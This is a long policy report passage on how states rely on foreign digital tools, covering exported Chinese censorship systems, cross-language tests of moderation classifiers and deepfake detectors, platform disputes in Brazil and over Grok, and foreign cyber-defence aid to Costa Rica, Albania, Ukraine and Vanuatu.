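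*Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes how the product works. A device inside the main telecoms operators scans a country's internet traffic and can filter or block it. Security agencies use other modules to search for users of virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where traffic is going, and then issue new blocking rules. Local staff maintain the lists of forbidden tools through a simple interface.

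The client government decides what to block, but Geedge controls almost everything else. Its engineers update the core software from China, and any new feature depends on them. Geedge also pools the addresses of VPN servers found in every customer country, so a server discovered in one can be blocked in another. Defensive services share attack data in the same way. The pool makes it harder for a government to leave, because it would lose the warnings that come from the others. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that students at a Chinese state laboratory received data on the customers' internet users.

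Geedge also set time limits on its clients' access, using licensing software from a subsidiary of the French company Thales. Thales replied that Geedge's product does not need this software to function and that the software has nothing to do with surveillance. When a licence expires, the buyer loses access unless the supplier renews it.

Neither Global Voices nor Tong and Cai describe a case in which Geedge or Beijing used this access against a client government. The files contain little on prices or contract terms and no explicit orders from the Chinese state. They are strong evidence of what the supplier could do and of what a customer would struggle to do without its help.

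The harm to citizens is easier to see. In Myanmar, Geedge helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that the junta had used the system to target individual activists, though the system could be used that way. Geedge has also worked on scam detection in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, so a state that wanted only protection from fraud might end up buying from a company that also supplies censorship technology.

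### Suppliers outside China

Sandvine, a Canadian company, first supplied Pakistan's firewall but left in 2023 under pressure from American sanctions. Geedge took over that year and built on Sandvine's hardware. Keohane and Nye would call Pakistan sensitive to the loss but not very vulnerable, because a supplier from a rival power was ready to replace Sandvine. The withdrawal probably did more to change who had access to Pakistan's network than to protect Pakistanis from censorship.

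The new system also combines Chinese technology with parts from elsewhere. Amnesty International's *Mass surveillance and censorship machine* (2025) traces components to Niagara Networks in the United States and to Thales. A separate system for intercepting communications uses technology from the German company Utimaco, which reached Pakistan through a firm in the United Arab Emirates. Niagara told Reuters that it follows American export rules and does not know who the end users are, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. Trade data that list a single exporting country for each deal hide this mixture. Several governments may also have some legal power over parts of one system, and the buyer may not know which.

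Vendors outside China can also have access to their customers' systems. Intellexa, a spyware vendor with an Israeli founder and companies in Europe, sells governments a phone-hacking tool called Predator. Spyware differs from a camera network or a filter, but the vendor's relationship with the buyer is similar. Drawing on leaked files, Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) concludes that Intellexa could remotely access customers' systems, even some on government premises, and so see whom those governments were spying on. Any service that a vendor maintains remotely carries the same risk, including one that only looks for malware.

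## Tests of imported moderation and detection tools in local languages and media

Researchers have tested whether two kinds of imported defensive AI work for the people they are meant to protect: classifiers that look for harmful posts, and detectors that look for fake audio and video. In most of the tests, the tools made more errors on languages and recordings unlike those they were trained on, but the size of the gap varied widely between tools.

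### How the tools learn

A moderation classifier usually starts as a language model trained on a large amount of text. Developers give it posts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and adjust its parameters so that harmful posts get high scores and harmless posts low ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then flags every post that scores above the operator's threshold, often 0.5. Developers train a fake-media detector in the same way, on genuine and synthetic recordings. The detector learns to recognise small traces that the generating software leaves, such as odd patterns in the high frequencies of a voice.

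Moderation and detection tools learn whatever separates the two sets of examples they are trained on, which may not be harm or fakery. If nearly all the genuine recordings come from American speakers, a detector may treat a Ghanaian accent as a sign of a fake. Social media platforms compress video, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on and adds distortions. Text moderation has similar problems when people mix two languages in one sentence or write Hindi in Latin letters, and a word that is an insult in one dialect can be friendly in another.

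More training data in a language doesn't always make moderation tools more accurate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites research on African American English, a dialect of the language with the most training data. Classifiers labelled tweets in the dialect offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, partly because the models copied errors made by the people who labelled the training examples.

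The threshold above which a tool flags a post can cause errors too. One toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless posts a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the French posts and 58 per cent of the Portuguese ones. An importing state could reduce these errors by setting a separate threshold for each language, if the vendor allows it.

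### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems: a keyword list, the toxicity classifier, a small and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test posts. Some posts were harmless but looked hateful, for example because they quoted an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slur or swear word.

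The table gives results for the two strongest systems in five of the languages. The ranking score is the chance that PolyGuard rates a hateful post above a harmless look-alike, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how accurately individual native speakers classified the same posts.

| Language | Large Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged / hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hate missed | PolyGuard's ranking score | Native speakers |
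| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless posts in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi, although it was built for both languages. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi than in any other language. A vendor that reported only wrongful flags could therefore mislead a buyer without lying, because Hindi speakers would appear to be the best treated when the models were mostly failing to interpret their posts.

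The test has weaknesses. All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that sells a rival approach to detection, though they published their code and tested none of the company's products. Alibaba and PolyGuard's developers built these models mainly to screen requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech on social media. The test posts are also deliberately difficult, so tools are unlikely to flag 60 per cent of ordinary harmless posts. None of the eleven languages is short of the digital text that developers need for training, so the gap is probably wider for low-resource languages such as Wolof or Quechua.

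### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The average ranking score in nine of the eleven languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models, the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. In Arabic the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

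Tools tested in smaller languages also do better in English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety filters in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English, where the best reached 98.6 out of 100. Sabadin and colleagues report that accuracy on *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test in South-East Asian languages, was lowest in Tagalog. The gap with English is less consistent in general language tasks such as sorting texts by topic, which is much easier than recognising a veiled threat. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was weakest in languages like Wolof.

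The best evidence that the gap can close comes from India. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a filter trained on safety data in English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 score, which combines how much harm a filter catches with how often its alarms are right, was 0.891 for English requests and averaged 0.879 for the Indian languages. The test data probably came from the same collection as the training data, which makes any filter look better than it will in use. Even so, the gap of 0.012 is far smaller than the Arabic and Hindi gaps above, which suggests that training data matter more than the languages themselves.

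The most capable system in any of the moderation tests here is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from late 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The newer models may do a good deal better in Arabic or Tagalog, but their English scores alone are not enough to show that.

### From test posts to real ones

Hate speech is much rarer on real platforms than in test collections. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detection models on 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries, all from a single day in September 2022 and each labelled by three people. It measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. The models scored 87 per cent on specially written test posts and 9 per cent on the real tweets.

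The best models for five European languages averaged 23.1 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish, at 38 and 34 per cent, account for most of this gap, so it may not reflect a general divide between Western and other languages. English scored 10.1 per cent, slightly below Arabic at 10.2. A tool's precision also falls when hateful posts are rarer. They made up 1.7 per cent of the Indian sample and 0.2 per cent of the Kenyan one, which may explain much of the difference between India's score of 43 per cent and Kenya's of 9.

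A model trained for Nigeria scored 31 per cent on Nigerian tweets, while Google's Perspective, a widely used commercial tool, scored 9 per cent. Both were tested on the same tweets, so the rarity of the content they were meant to detect cannot explain the difference.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the sample to 540,000 tweets and added GPT-5.1, which caught much of the hate speech, but only by also flagging a great many harmless tweets. The models did particularly badly in non-European languages, and they again did worse in English than in several other European languages.

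### Ten million posts

A worked example shows why a small rise in errors matters so much. Suppose people in one country publish 10 million posts a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are harmful. Let π be the share of posts that are harmful, r the share of harmful posts the filter catches, and f the share of lawful posts it flags by mistake. The filter's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is

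precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The error rates below are invented. They compare one filter in two languages, the one its vendor knows best and one the filter handles less well.

| | Vendor's main language | Local language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful posts caught (r) | 90% | 70% |
| Lawful posts flagged (f) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful posts removed | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Harmful posts left online | 1,000 | 3,000 |
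| Lawful posts removed | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 47% | 12% |

If the platform deletes everything the filter flags, the local-language version removes about 40,000 more lawful posts every day and leaves three times as many harmful ones online. It wrongly flags only one lawful post in 200, but seven of every eight posts it removes are lawful.

A buyer could easily miss the filter's lower precision in the local language during a demonstration. If the vendor tests the filter on a collection in which half the posts are harmful, its precision is 99.9 per cent in the main language and 99.3 per cent in the local one. A ministry should ask for results on a random sample of its own country's posts.

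The usual remedy is to have people check what the filter flags, which in the example means about 19,000 posts a day in the main language and 57,000 in the local one. Moderators in Africa, Asia and South America have told researchers that they each review 700 to 1,000 posts a day. At that rate, the main language would need 19 to 27 moderators and the local one 57 to 81. The tool's weaker performance in the local language therefore triples the staff needed, and trained staff may be harder to find for that language.

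Human review works up to a point. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, estimated that reviewing the 1 per cent of tweets a model ranked as most likely to be hateful, about 9,200 a day, would catch 60 per cent of the hate. Catching 76 per cent would require reviewing ten times as many.

The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues estimates how many moderators a whole platform would need. Preventing most exposure to hateful tweets would take about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. At the staffing levels the platform reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese went almost unmoderated. Spanish and Portuguese have plenty of digital text, so the researchers blame the platform's spending more than the technology. They estimate that preventing 80 per cent of exposure in German would cost 21 million dollars a year, less than half the maximum fine under the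 German law of the time. A small state with a small fine, or none, gives a platform far less reason to pay for moderation.

### Voices and faces

Language matters less for detecting fake voices than for moderating text, because a synthetic voice can leave the same traces whatever words it speaks. *AT-ADD* (2026), a public contest for detectors, compared 58 languages by how many training clips each had. The five best systems averaged an F1 score of 81.7 per cent in languages with fewer than 100 clips and 86.8 per cent in those with at least 1,000. The winning system's scores were much closer, at 90.2 and 91.8 per cent respectively.

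Results for a single language depend heavily on the detector. *DeepFense* (2026) compares systems by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector is equally likely to mislabel a real recording and a fake one. For Swahili it was about 15 per cent with one family of detectors and about 2 per cent with two others. After training on a different set of fakes, the detectors did worst on German out of the 23 languages, with error rates of 29 to 36 per cent. A state choosing a detector would learn far more from a test in its own language than from knowing that the language is small.

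*AUDDT* (2025) reports that one fake-audio detector got 80 per cent of recordings right on a mostly European collection and 26 per cent right on a Japanese one. But volunteers made the Japanese recordings on smartphones, so the microphones may explain part of the drop. The detector also called 82 per cent of real recordings fake after ordinary noise-removal software had cleaned them.

*SpeechFake* (2025) isolates the effect of language better, because its detectors were trained on every kind of fake in the test, but only in English and Chinese. They did worse on other languages, especially French and Hindi. *XMAD-Bench* (2025) finds that an unfamiliar language made little difference to accuracy, while fakes from unfamiliar software reduced it sharply. If so, an importing state mainly needs frequent updates from its supplier, and a cut-off would weaken its detection soon after the next generation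 of fakes appeared.

Poor sound quality also makes deepfake audio detectors less accurate. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), background noise raised a detector's equal error rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent. Training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55 per cent, so a buyer can ask the vendor to fix this before signing a contract.

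Tests on video are less encouraging. For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 50,000 clips, many of them compressed and edited on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Leading detectors with high reported accuracy on other data did far worse on these clips.

The evidence on faces is older and thinner. A 2021 study of three popular detectors, summarised in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), found sizeable differences in error rates between racial groups. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a newer detector, reports that Black and Asian faces stood out among the detector's 300 worst mistakes on some 60,000 test videos, as did eyeglasses and poor image quality. It does not calculate error rates for each group. These findings are a reason to test a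 detector on African or Asian faces before buying it, but they are a weak basis for any claim about how large the bias is.

### Moderators, users and fact-checkers

Controlled tests leave out how companies use the tools. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), an 18-month study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, covers Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, which together have some 270 million speakers. It draws on interviews with moderators, company staff and users, and on a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

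In the survey, 41 per cent of respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The share was 58 per cent among speakers of Tamil, 42 for Quechua, 41 for Maghrebi Arabic and 22 for Kiswahili. Some posts surely broke the rules, so these are not error rates. The survey also had no English-speaking group for comparison.

According to the interviews, Tamil moderators sometimes judged posts that software had already translated into English, without knowing the original language. Companies had Tunisians review posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well, and had mostly Kenyans review Kiswahili posts from Tanzania. Some Quechua speakers chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because nobody seemed to moderate it. This let them speak more freely, but it also let others abuse them in Quechua.

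A human check therefore doesn't guarantee local knowledge, and more data wouldn't solve everything. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages. They argue that the companies' control of user data and low investment in less profitable markets also hold back local tools.

Journalists and election monitors face the same problem with fake media. Since March 2023, the human rights organisation WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers who cannot judge a recording themselves with forensic experts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* lists "leaked" conversations from the Bolivian and Iraqi elections among that year's deceptive media. WITNESS (2025) reports that poor footage, several layers of editing and the variety of languages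 make detectors less useful in such cases. It calls the difference between the tools' performance in the laboratory and their performance for these users the "detection equity gap".

WITNESS's casework can't measure that gap, because people send it recordings they couldn't verify themselves. But a simple calculation suggests the problem is real. Suppose an election monitor receives 100 noisy phone recordings, ten of them fake, and uses a detector with the 16 per cent error rate above. The detector will flag about eight of the fakes and about 15 genuine recordings. A politician caught on one of those genuine recordings could then cite the detector as proof of innocence.

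### The rules that come with the tool

A filter that made no mistakes would still apply somebody's definition of what to remove. Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube mostly use one set of rules worldwide, often derived from American law and norms. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste harassment because the American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Moderators in the Maghreb had to approve images that their society considered immodest. Companies had translated the rules from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and some Quechua insults went unpunished because they had no Spanish equivalent.

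TikTok adapts more of its rules to each place. Moderators could leave up a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from Tunisia, but had to remove it if it came from a Gulf country. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians could not.

Moderating by local norms has drawbacks as well as advantages. Companies defend uniform rules partly because they make it harder for an authoritarian government to have its critics removed, and adapting to national norms can silence women or gay people who want to challenge those norms. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has people moderate content from their own country by that country's norms. Its users seem satisfied, but it has only three million of them.

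A state that buys a moderation filter can write its own rules, if the contract allows it. On a foreign platform, it can only pass a law and try to enforce it. Germany had such a law in 2022, but Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed hateful German tweets no more often than hateful tweets in languages not covered by one.

### Brazil, Europe and Washington

Brazil has gone further than most states in enforcing its rules. In August 2024 Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked X nationwide. The court had ordered X to suspend accounts it accused of spreading falsehoods and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, closed its Brazilian office and failed to name a legal representative in the country. Elon Musk, its owner, called the orders illegal censorship of political opponents, and X objected that many were secret. The court let X return less than six weeks later, after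 it had blocked the accounts, paid its fines and named a representative.

X's home government intervened the following year. In July 2025 President Donald Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and what he called secret and unlawful censorship orders to American platforms. The United States also imposed financial sanctions on Moraes. Brazil's court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and the United States lifted the sanctions in December.

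Both governments had a reasonable point. Brazil was applying its law to a company that did business there, as any state may. The American complaint was strongest where the orders affected people in the United States, whose speech the American constitution protects. Hiding an account only from users in Brazil would meet Brazil's main concern without deciding what Americans can read, so a demand to remove it worldwide is much harder to defend.

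Washington has put similar pressure on Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for breaking transparency rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The fine did not concern the removal of any particular post. Later that month the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation, accusing them of pressing American companies to suppress American views. European officials replied that the law applies only in Europe and that elected legislators had passed it.

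Brazil and the European Union are large markets, and both kept their rules. A weak state has more to fear from a tariff and might drop a rule before anyone made a threat.

### The blocking of Grok

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia suspended access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had it produce sexualised images of real people. Indonesia's government called such images a violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator objected that X relied on users to report the images instead of preventing them. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports X's response that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This response puts the blame on the user, as the law often does with a tool that has many lawful uses. But punishing users does nothing for the person in the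 picture until after the harm, and the user responsible may be anonymous or abroad.

X also limited public image generation to paying customers. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI, called this a "scam", according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026).

Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within weeks, after X responded by promising new safeguards. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Neither government could check the safeguards from inside. Similarly, India could order Instagram to remove content but could not repair its filter.

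This dispute was less a clash of national values than Brazil's was, because many people in the supplier's own country also wanted the rule that Indonesia and Malaysia were enforcing. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in the same week that the two countries blocked Grok. In November two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, arguing that they had left out safeguards when they built Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

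Grok was also easy to do without, as TikTok had been in Pakistan, because people had plenty of other chatbots to use.

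## Case histories: states defended by foreign governments and firms

A government that has just lost its tax system to hackers has far less choice about whose help it accepts than one deciding whether to use a chatbot. In four of the six cases below, foreigners helped a state under attack. In the other two, a foreign supplier reportedly gave its own or another government a way to spy on the supplier's customers.

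| Case | Threat | Who helped | Access the helper got | What it achieved | What stayed behind, and what the customer conceded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa Rica, from 2022 | Criminal ransomware | Mainly the United States | Visiting teams; security software in ministries | Quicker recovery; monitoring day and night | A team of 21; Chinese firms shut out of 5G |
| Albania, from 2022 | Destructive attack attributed to Iran | Microsoft and American agencies | Government networks during the investigation | Recovery and a named culprit | Training, partly cancelled; a break with Iran |
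| Ukraine, from 2022 | Russian hacking and missiles | Western governments and firms | State data on foreign clouds; live attack data | The state kept working | Copies of state data abroad; exposure to American pressure |
| Vanuatu, 2022 | Ransomware | Australia | A visiting team | Email back after about a month | A security pact that Vanuatu never ratified |
| Crypto AG's customers, 1970–2018 | Eavesdropping | A Swiss firm that foreign spies secretly owned | The design of the ciphers | Probably some protection from weaker rivals | Their secrets |
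| African Union headquarters, 2012–17 | None in particular; a new building needed a network | China | The building and its computer systems | A working headquarters | Reported nightly copies of its data, which China denies |

### Costa Rica after Conti

In April 2022 Conti, a criminal gang with links to Russia, broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded 20 million dollars not to publish taxpayers' data. Weeks later another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund and reportedly asked for 5 million in bitcoin. The government refused to pay, and the effects lasted until the end of June, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Pacheco (2026) reports in *Micitt* that until then the state's cyber security had depended on three people who worked from eight to four, Monday to Friday.

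In March 2023 the United States offered Costa Rica 25 million dollars, mainly for a national security operations centre, where analysts watch government networks for signs of attack. Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023) reports that President Rodrigo Chaves had asked for the money, which would also pay for training, hardware and software licences. That August the American military added 9.8 million dollars for a second centre, in the public security ministry.

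In November 2024 ransomware hit RECOPE, Costa Rica's state oil company. The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program* reports that a small team of State Department staff and contractors from two firms reached San José about 36 hours after the request for help. They expelled the intruders, restored data from backups and got the systems running again. The team stayed for roughly ten days and then helped online until mid-December, at a total cost of around 500,000 dollars. The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* (2025), an opinion article by two think-tank analysts, describes this as helping to repel the attack. It would be more accurate to say that the team helped RECOPE recover quickly, because the intruders had been inside for several months and disrupted the company's work for days.

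The permanent team matters more than this one rescue. It now has 21 specialists who work around the clock, and none of the attacks in 2026 has paralysed an institution as Conti did. Pacheco reports that Gezer Molina, the team's head, said in an interview that Costa Rican warnings had let the Dominican Republic block attacks minutes before they arrived. The science and technology ministry (MICITT) says in its annual report, *Memoria 2025-2026*, that the team helped the government lift the state of emergency.

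Incidents still rose from 15 in 2025 to 35 in the first eleven months of 2026, perhaps because Costa Rica is suffering more attacks, or because a better team is noticing more of them. The headline figures don't show which. *Rubio pledges US support for Costa Rica's fight against cyberattacks, drug trafficking* (Ching, 2025) reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke of 110 million attacks a year. The ministry counted some 75,000 attempts in 2026 against the bodies it monitors, so the two must be counting very different things.

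### The 5G decree

General Laura Richardson, who then led U.S. Southern Command, announced the second grant in San José on 21 August 2023. Two days later Chaves signed a decree on 5G mobile networks. It excludes suppliers from countries that have not adopted the principles of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that China has not joined. The decree shut out Huawei, which had won the contracts for the state operator's 3G and 4G networks.

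Cascante Segura and Aguilar Agüero (2025) report in *Relaciones Estados Unidos-Costa Rica* that Huawei bid 9.7 million dollars for the new network, while the next cheapest bidder, a consortium with Ericsson, bid 22.2 million. The difference of 12.5 million dollars is half the first American grant. It is only a rough estimate of what the concession cost, since Huawei may have bid low to keep its place and the bids may have covered different equipment.

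No published document makes the aid conditional on the decree. But Chaves publicly linked the two when he defended the decree by saying that the attacks had shown which nations were Costa Rica's friends. He may have acted from gratitude or conviction as much as from pressure. China's embassy objected that the convention deals with judicial cooperation in criminal cases, not with cyber security, and that most of its members let Chinese firms build 5G networks. This is a fair criticism of the decree's wording. But a government can have good reasons to distrust a supplier that answers to Beijing, and the convention let Chaves exclude one without naming China.

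American pressure became much more open in 2025. During a visit in February, Rubio promised to help punish officials who worked against the country's interests. The United States then cancelled the visas of legislators who had opposed the decree, and of a judge on the constitutional court, which was still considering a challenge to the decree. One of the court's most experienced members called this direct interference in the judiciary. None of the aid agreements mentioned visas, but the cancellations may have harmed Costa Rica's sovereignty most, because they affected the judges who decide what the government may do.

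Cascante Segura and Aguilar Agüero also tested whether American aid affected Costa Rica's votes at the United Nations. Aid had no significant correlation with how often the two countries agreed on resolutions that Washington listed as important. A strong correlation of 0.66 appears only when the researchers express that agreement as a share of all resolutions. This measure also rises when Washington lists more resolutions, and their figures imply that the listed share rose from about 18 per cent in 2001 to 36 per cent in 2024. The votes are therefore weak evidence of a concession by Costa Rica.

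### Albania and dependence on foreign attribution

In July 2022 attackers locked and wiped computers across the Albanian government, weeks after it closed most of its service counters and moved the work online. Microsoft investigated at the government's request, and the FBI sent staff. Both concluded that Iranian state hackers were responsible and had got in more than a year earlier. Microsoft estimated that the destructive part of the attack affected less than a tenth of the systems. American military specialists later spent several months searching Albanian networks for other intruders.

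Iran denied involvement, but it had a grievance against Albania, which shelters about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Albania had taken them in at the request of its protector, the United States, and doing so helped make it a target.

On 7 September Albania broke off relations with Iran and gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. It also reportedly considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Albania relied on foreign investigators to identify the attacker and could not have made these decisions as confidently without them. The evidence looks sound. Microsoft published technical details that outside specialists could examine, and the group that claimed the attack kept hitting Albanian targets while denouncing the exiles. But Microsoft and the FBI are both American, and the United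 States was already in conflict with Iran. A weak state in Albania's position would have struggled to notice if its helpers had made a mistake or left something out.

*Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains why few states can publicly blame a foreign government for a cyber attack. Doing so takes advanced intelligence and an understanding of the consequences of a mistake. Western governments often share too little evidence to persuade others to join their accusations, and many governments in poorer countries have more urgent priorities.

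A dispute in Costa Rica shows how much can depend on a foreign helper's wording. In late 2024 Costa Rican officials and the American embassy traced intrusions into the country's telecoms systems to criminal groups in China, according to Ching. The Chinese embassy denied it. *Diálogo Américas*, a magazine that the American military publishes, called the intrusions espionage in its headline, "Costa Rica, US Cybersecurity Collaboration Uncovers Chinese Espionage". Criminals based in China call for a very different response from spies working for Beijing.

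Costa Rica has since acquired a forensic laboratory for its science ministry, judicial police and intelligence service, partly so that it can trace attackers itself. Singapore publicly attributed a cyberattack for the first time in 2025, when it named a hacking group that others link to China. Both countries still rely on some foreign evidence, but they are better able to question what their foreign helpers tell them.

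### Ukraine's data, donors and the March 2025 pause

Ukrainian law kept much of the government's data out of foreign clouds until parliament changed it about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Amazon then helped copy more than 10 petabytes of data from ministries, universities and companies, partly on rugged storage boxes it sent in through Poland. Microsoft reported that one of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data centre. In Krasner's terms, Ukraine gave up some control over what crossed its borders so that its institutions could keep functioning at home.

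Foreign firms also protected the computers that stayed in Ukraine. Microsoft spotted new destructive software hours before the invasion and updated its antivirus product to detect it within three hours. More than a dozen other companies, including Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, donated tools and intelligence worth about $40 million through the American Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative.

It is hard to say how much of Ukraine's resilience came from abroad. Russia had been attacking Ukrainian networks since 2014, so Ukraine's own staff had years of practice, and Microsoft was judging the success of products it sells. Hackers still cut off Kyivstar, the largest mobile operator, in December 2023, and a year later another attack took the state's main registers offline for weeks.

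On 5 March 2025, days after President Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky at the White House, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. The sharing resumed less than a week later, on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Although the pause mainly concerned military intelligence rather than cyber defence, it is the clearest case in this section of a protector withholding help until the protected state changed its policy.

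Companies as well as governments can withhold technology that a state uses for its defence. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. Musk had reason to fear being drawn into a war, and no law obliged Starlink to support an attack, but Ukraine had no way to appeal against his decision.

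### Vanuatu's refusals

Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, lost its government email, websites and databases to hackers in November 2022. Officials used pen and paper and their private email accounts instead. Australia sent specialists to help rebuild the network, and most services came back over the following month or so.

In December the two countries signed a security agreement that covered cyber security, policing and disaster relief. They had been discussing one since 2018, so the attack did not cause the agreement, though it must have strengthened the case for it. Opponents in Vanuatu objected that the pact compromised the country's tradition of non-alignment. Parliament never ratified it, and the prime minister who signed it lost office in 2023. In September 2025 his successors put off signing a larger agreement, worth about 500 million Australian dollars, because some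 ministers feared that it would restrict infrastructure funding from other countries, especially China.

Australia nevertheless remained Vanuatu's largest donor. Vanuatu has hardly any bargaining power, but Australia's threats to withdraw help are less credible because it badly wants to keep China from becoming Vanuatu's main security partner. China corresponds to the rival supplier in the worked bargain. Vanuatu would lose this protection against the withdrawal of help if the powers stopped competing for the islands.

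### When donors cut aid

American aid shrank abruptly in early 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Guts Foreign Aid* (2025) reports that the US government ended 5,800 awards from USAID, its development agency, and 4,100 State Department grants. The cuts included more than $175 million in cyber security programmes, according to the Cipher Brief.

Washington Technology's *IBM contract for overseas cyber assistance canned amid USAID shutdown* (2025) describes a five-year, 95-million-dollar contract under which IBM placed its cyber security staff in Albania, Moldova and other countries in the region. When the United States cancelled the contract, Albania lost support from the ally whose request had exposed it to Iran. This kind of help ends with the contract, whereas local staff keep what they have learned.

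dev.ua's *US cuts cybersecurity aid to Ukraine* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, describes how the cuts disrupted a $128 million project run by the consulting firm DAI. Staff went on leave, and equipment for threat detection and backups never reached its intended recipients, which included the electricity grid operator, the tax service and the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, but a Ukrainian specialist who had worked on American-funded projects confirmed on the record that many had stopped halfway. The United States also lost a source of information about Russian hacking methods, which DAI had helped to pass to American defenders.

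Other donors filled part of the gap. In 2024 the Tallinn Mechanism, a group of Western states, had announced about 200 million dollars for Ukraine's civilian cyber defence. The United States had promised half, but the new administration froze its share. Canada, Britain and Japan quickly increased their own funding. By late 2025 the group's commitments came to more than 241.7 million euros, according to the Government of Sweden's *Tallinn Mechanism partners commit over 241.7 million euros* (2025). This total counts commitments rather than deliveries, so it may include American money that never arrived. The group now has 14 members, more donors than most weak states could call on, and in 2026 it opened to private companies.

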